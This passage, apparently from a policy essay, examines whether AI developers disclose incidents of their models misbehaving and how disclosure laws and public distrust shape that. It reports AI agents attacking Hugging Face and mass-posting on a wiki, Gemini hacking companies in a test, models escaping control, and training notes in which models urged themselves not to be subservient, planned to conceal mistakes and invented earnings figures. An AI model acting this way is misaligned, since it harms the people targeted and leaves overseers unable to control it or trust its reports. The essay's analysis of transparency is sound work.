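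Some people gave OpenAI no credit for candour. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a split between those who took the company's announcement as an admission of fault and those who saw it as promotion. Dismissing all of it as publicity was a mistake, because the announcement described a serious security failure as well as advertising how capable the models were.

### Whether OpenAI could have stayed silent

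The law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that it may have fallen outside the state laws on reporting AI incidents. But by the time OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, the victim had already made the attack public and was investigating.

If admitting the attack at once would cost a company $100 million and exposure after silence would cost $400 million, silence is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is below 25%. The chance was probably well above that, because hundreds of agents were involved and Hugging Face was already studying the traces they had left. OpenAI's quick admission is therefore only weak evidence that it would disclose an attack that nobody else had noticed.

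OpenAI's handling of a less visible incident supports this caution. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), Google was also slow to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. It waited nearly two months, and told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

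The German wiki incident was less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, which may partly explain OpenAI's silence. These cases fit the idea that developers disclose more readily when they expect someone else to disclose the incident if they don't. But because they include only incidents that came to light, they can't show how often developers successfully conceal them.

### More disclosures under pressure

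Developers published more after the attack, at least in absolute terms. Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own records and reported that their models had also escaped control. In mid-September, about a week after Hawley opened his investigation, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six new incidents.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes incidents that OpenAI disclosed. While training an unreleased version of Astra, OpenAI found 27 cases in which the model had left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans. GPT-5.6 Sol had left notes about concealing mistakes, and another model had invented earnings figures after failing to find the real ones. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the notes. OpenAI could also expect the notes to make headlines, and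 The Irish Times quoted one in the title of its article *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

This counts against the idea that hostility simply silences developers. But OpenAI promised the framework only after outsiders had exposed the wiki incident, the framework is voluntary, and none of the six cases seemed as serious as the Hugging Face attack. A developer that discloses more incidents also isn't necessarily more candid. If it reports 2 of 4 incidents one year and 8 of 40 the next, it has disclosed four times as many, but the share it discloses has fallen from 50% to 20%.

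Developers' own explanations don't settle whether distrust discourages disclosure, because they may be self-serving. OpenAI blamed the lack of a "systematic approach" for disclosures that had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". That may be true, but a missing procedure is less embarrassing than a wish to avoid bad publicity. Amodei has said that Anthropic keeps warning the public even when people accuse it of hype. His statement suggests that criticism does not deter the company, but it also makes the company look brave. If a developer did say that hostile coverage had made it publish less, it would have an interest in saying so, because it would benefit from gentler coverage.

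### When disclosure is compulsory

A law that requires disclosure weakens the argument that distrust discourages it, because developers can no longer legally respond to criticism by keeping quiet. So far, the laws leave most decisions about what to disclose to the developers. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general US duty to reveal dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must report cybersecurity incidents within four business days, but only those they judge material to investors.

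California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only in certain circumstances and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

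The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Other developers might conclude that reporting an incident leads to an investigation. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. But the AI Office objected to missing information, so developers might also conclude that they should report more fully.

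Even a broad legal duty to report problems would leave developers to decide how hard to look for them. Suppose two developers' models each misbehave seriously 20 times a year. One developer catches 90% of the cases and reports 18, while the other catches 10% and reports 2. If the public penalises the developer that reports more, it favours the one that knows less about its own models. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments, and suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody punishes them for finding problems.

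### A smaller discount for a fuller report

Readers can avoid encouraging silence by discounting a company's claims less when its report adds details that could have proved the company wrong, such as the number of agents in an attack or the exact instructions they received. Length alone does not justify a smaller discount, since OpenAI's 37-page report included neither detail.

A company also deserves more credit for admitting something it could easily have kept secret. OpenAI's disclosure of the notes it found while training its models should therefore raise a reader's trust in its reporting more than its admission about Hugging Face, which it would have struggled to hide. The content of the notes should also make the reader more worried about the models. Mowshowitz separates these judgements in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He praises OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment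 and telling the public about it, but criticises it for failing to grasp how serious the problems were.

Suppose a reader sets *h*, the chance that a report is faithful, at 0.8 for a full report and 0.4 for a thin one. If the developer's test is as accurate as the disinterested tester's, an all-clear raises her belief that the model is safe from 0.70 to 0.89 in the full report and to 0.78 in the thin one. The discounts are about 7 and 18 points. At $10 million a point, the developer gains about $110 million by publishing the full report, so doing so is worthwhile if the flaws it admits cost it less than that. Readers' trust alone would not persuade it to admit a flaw that threatened a multibillion-dollar launch.
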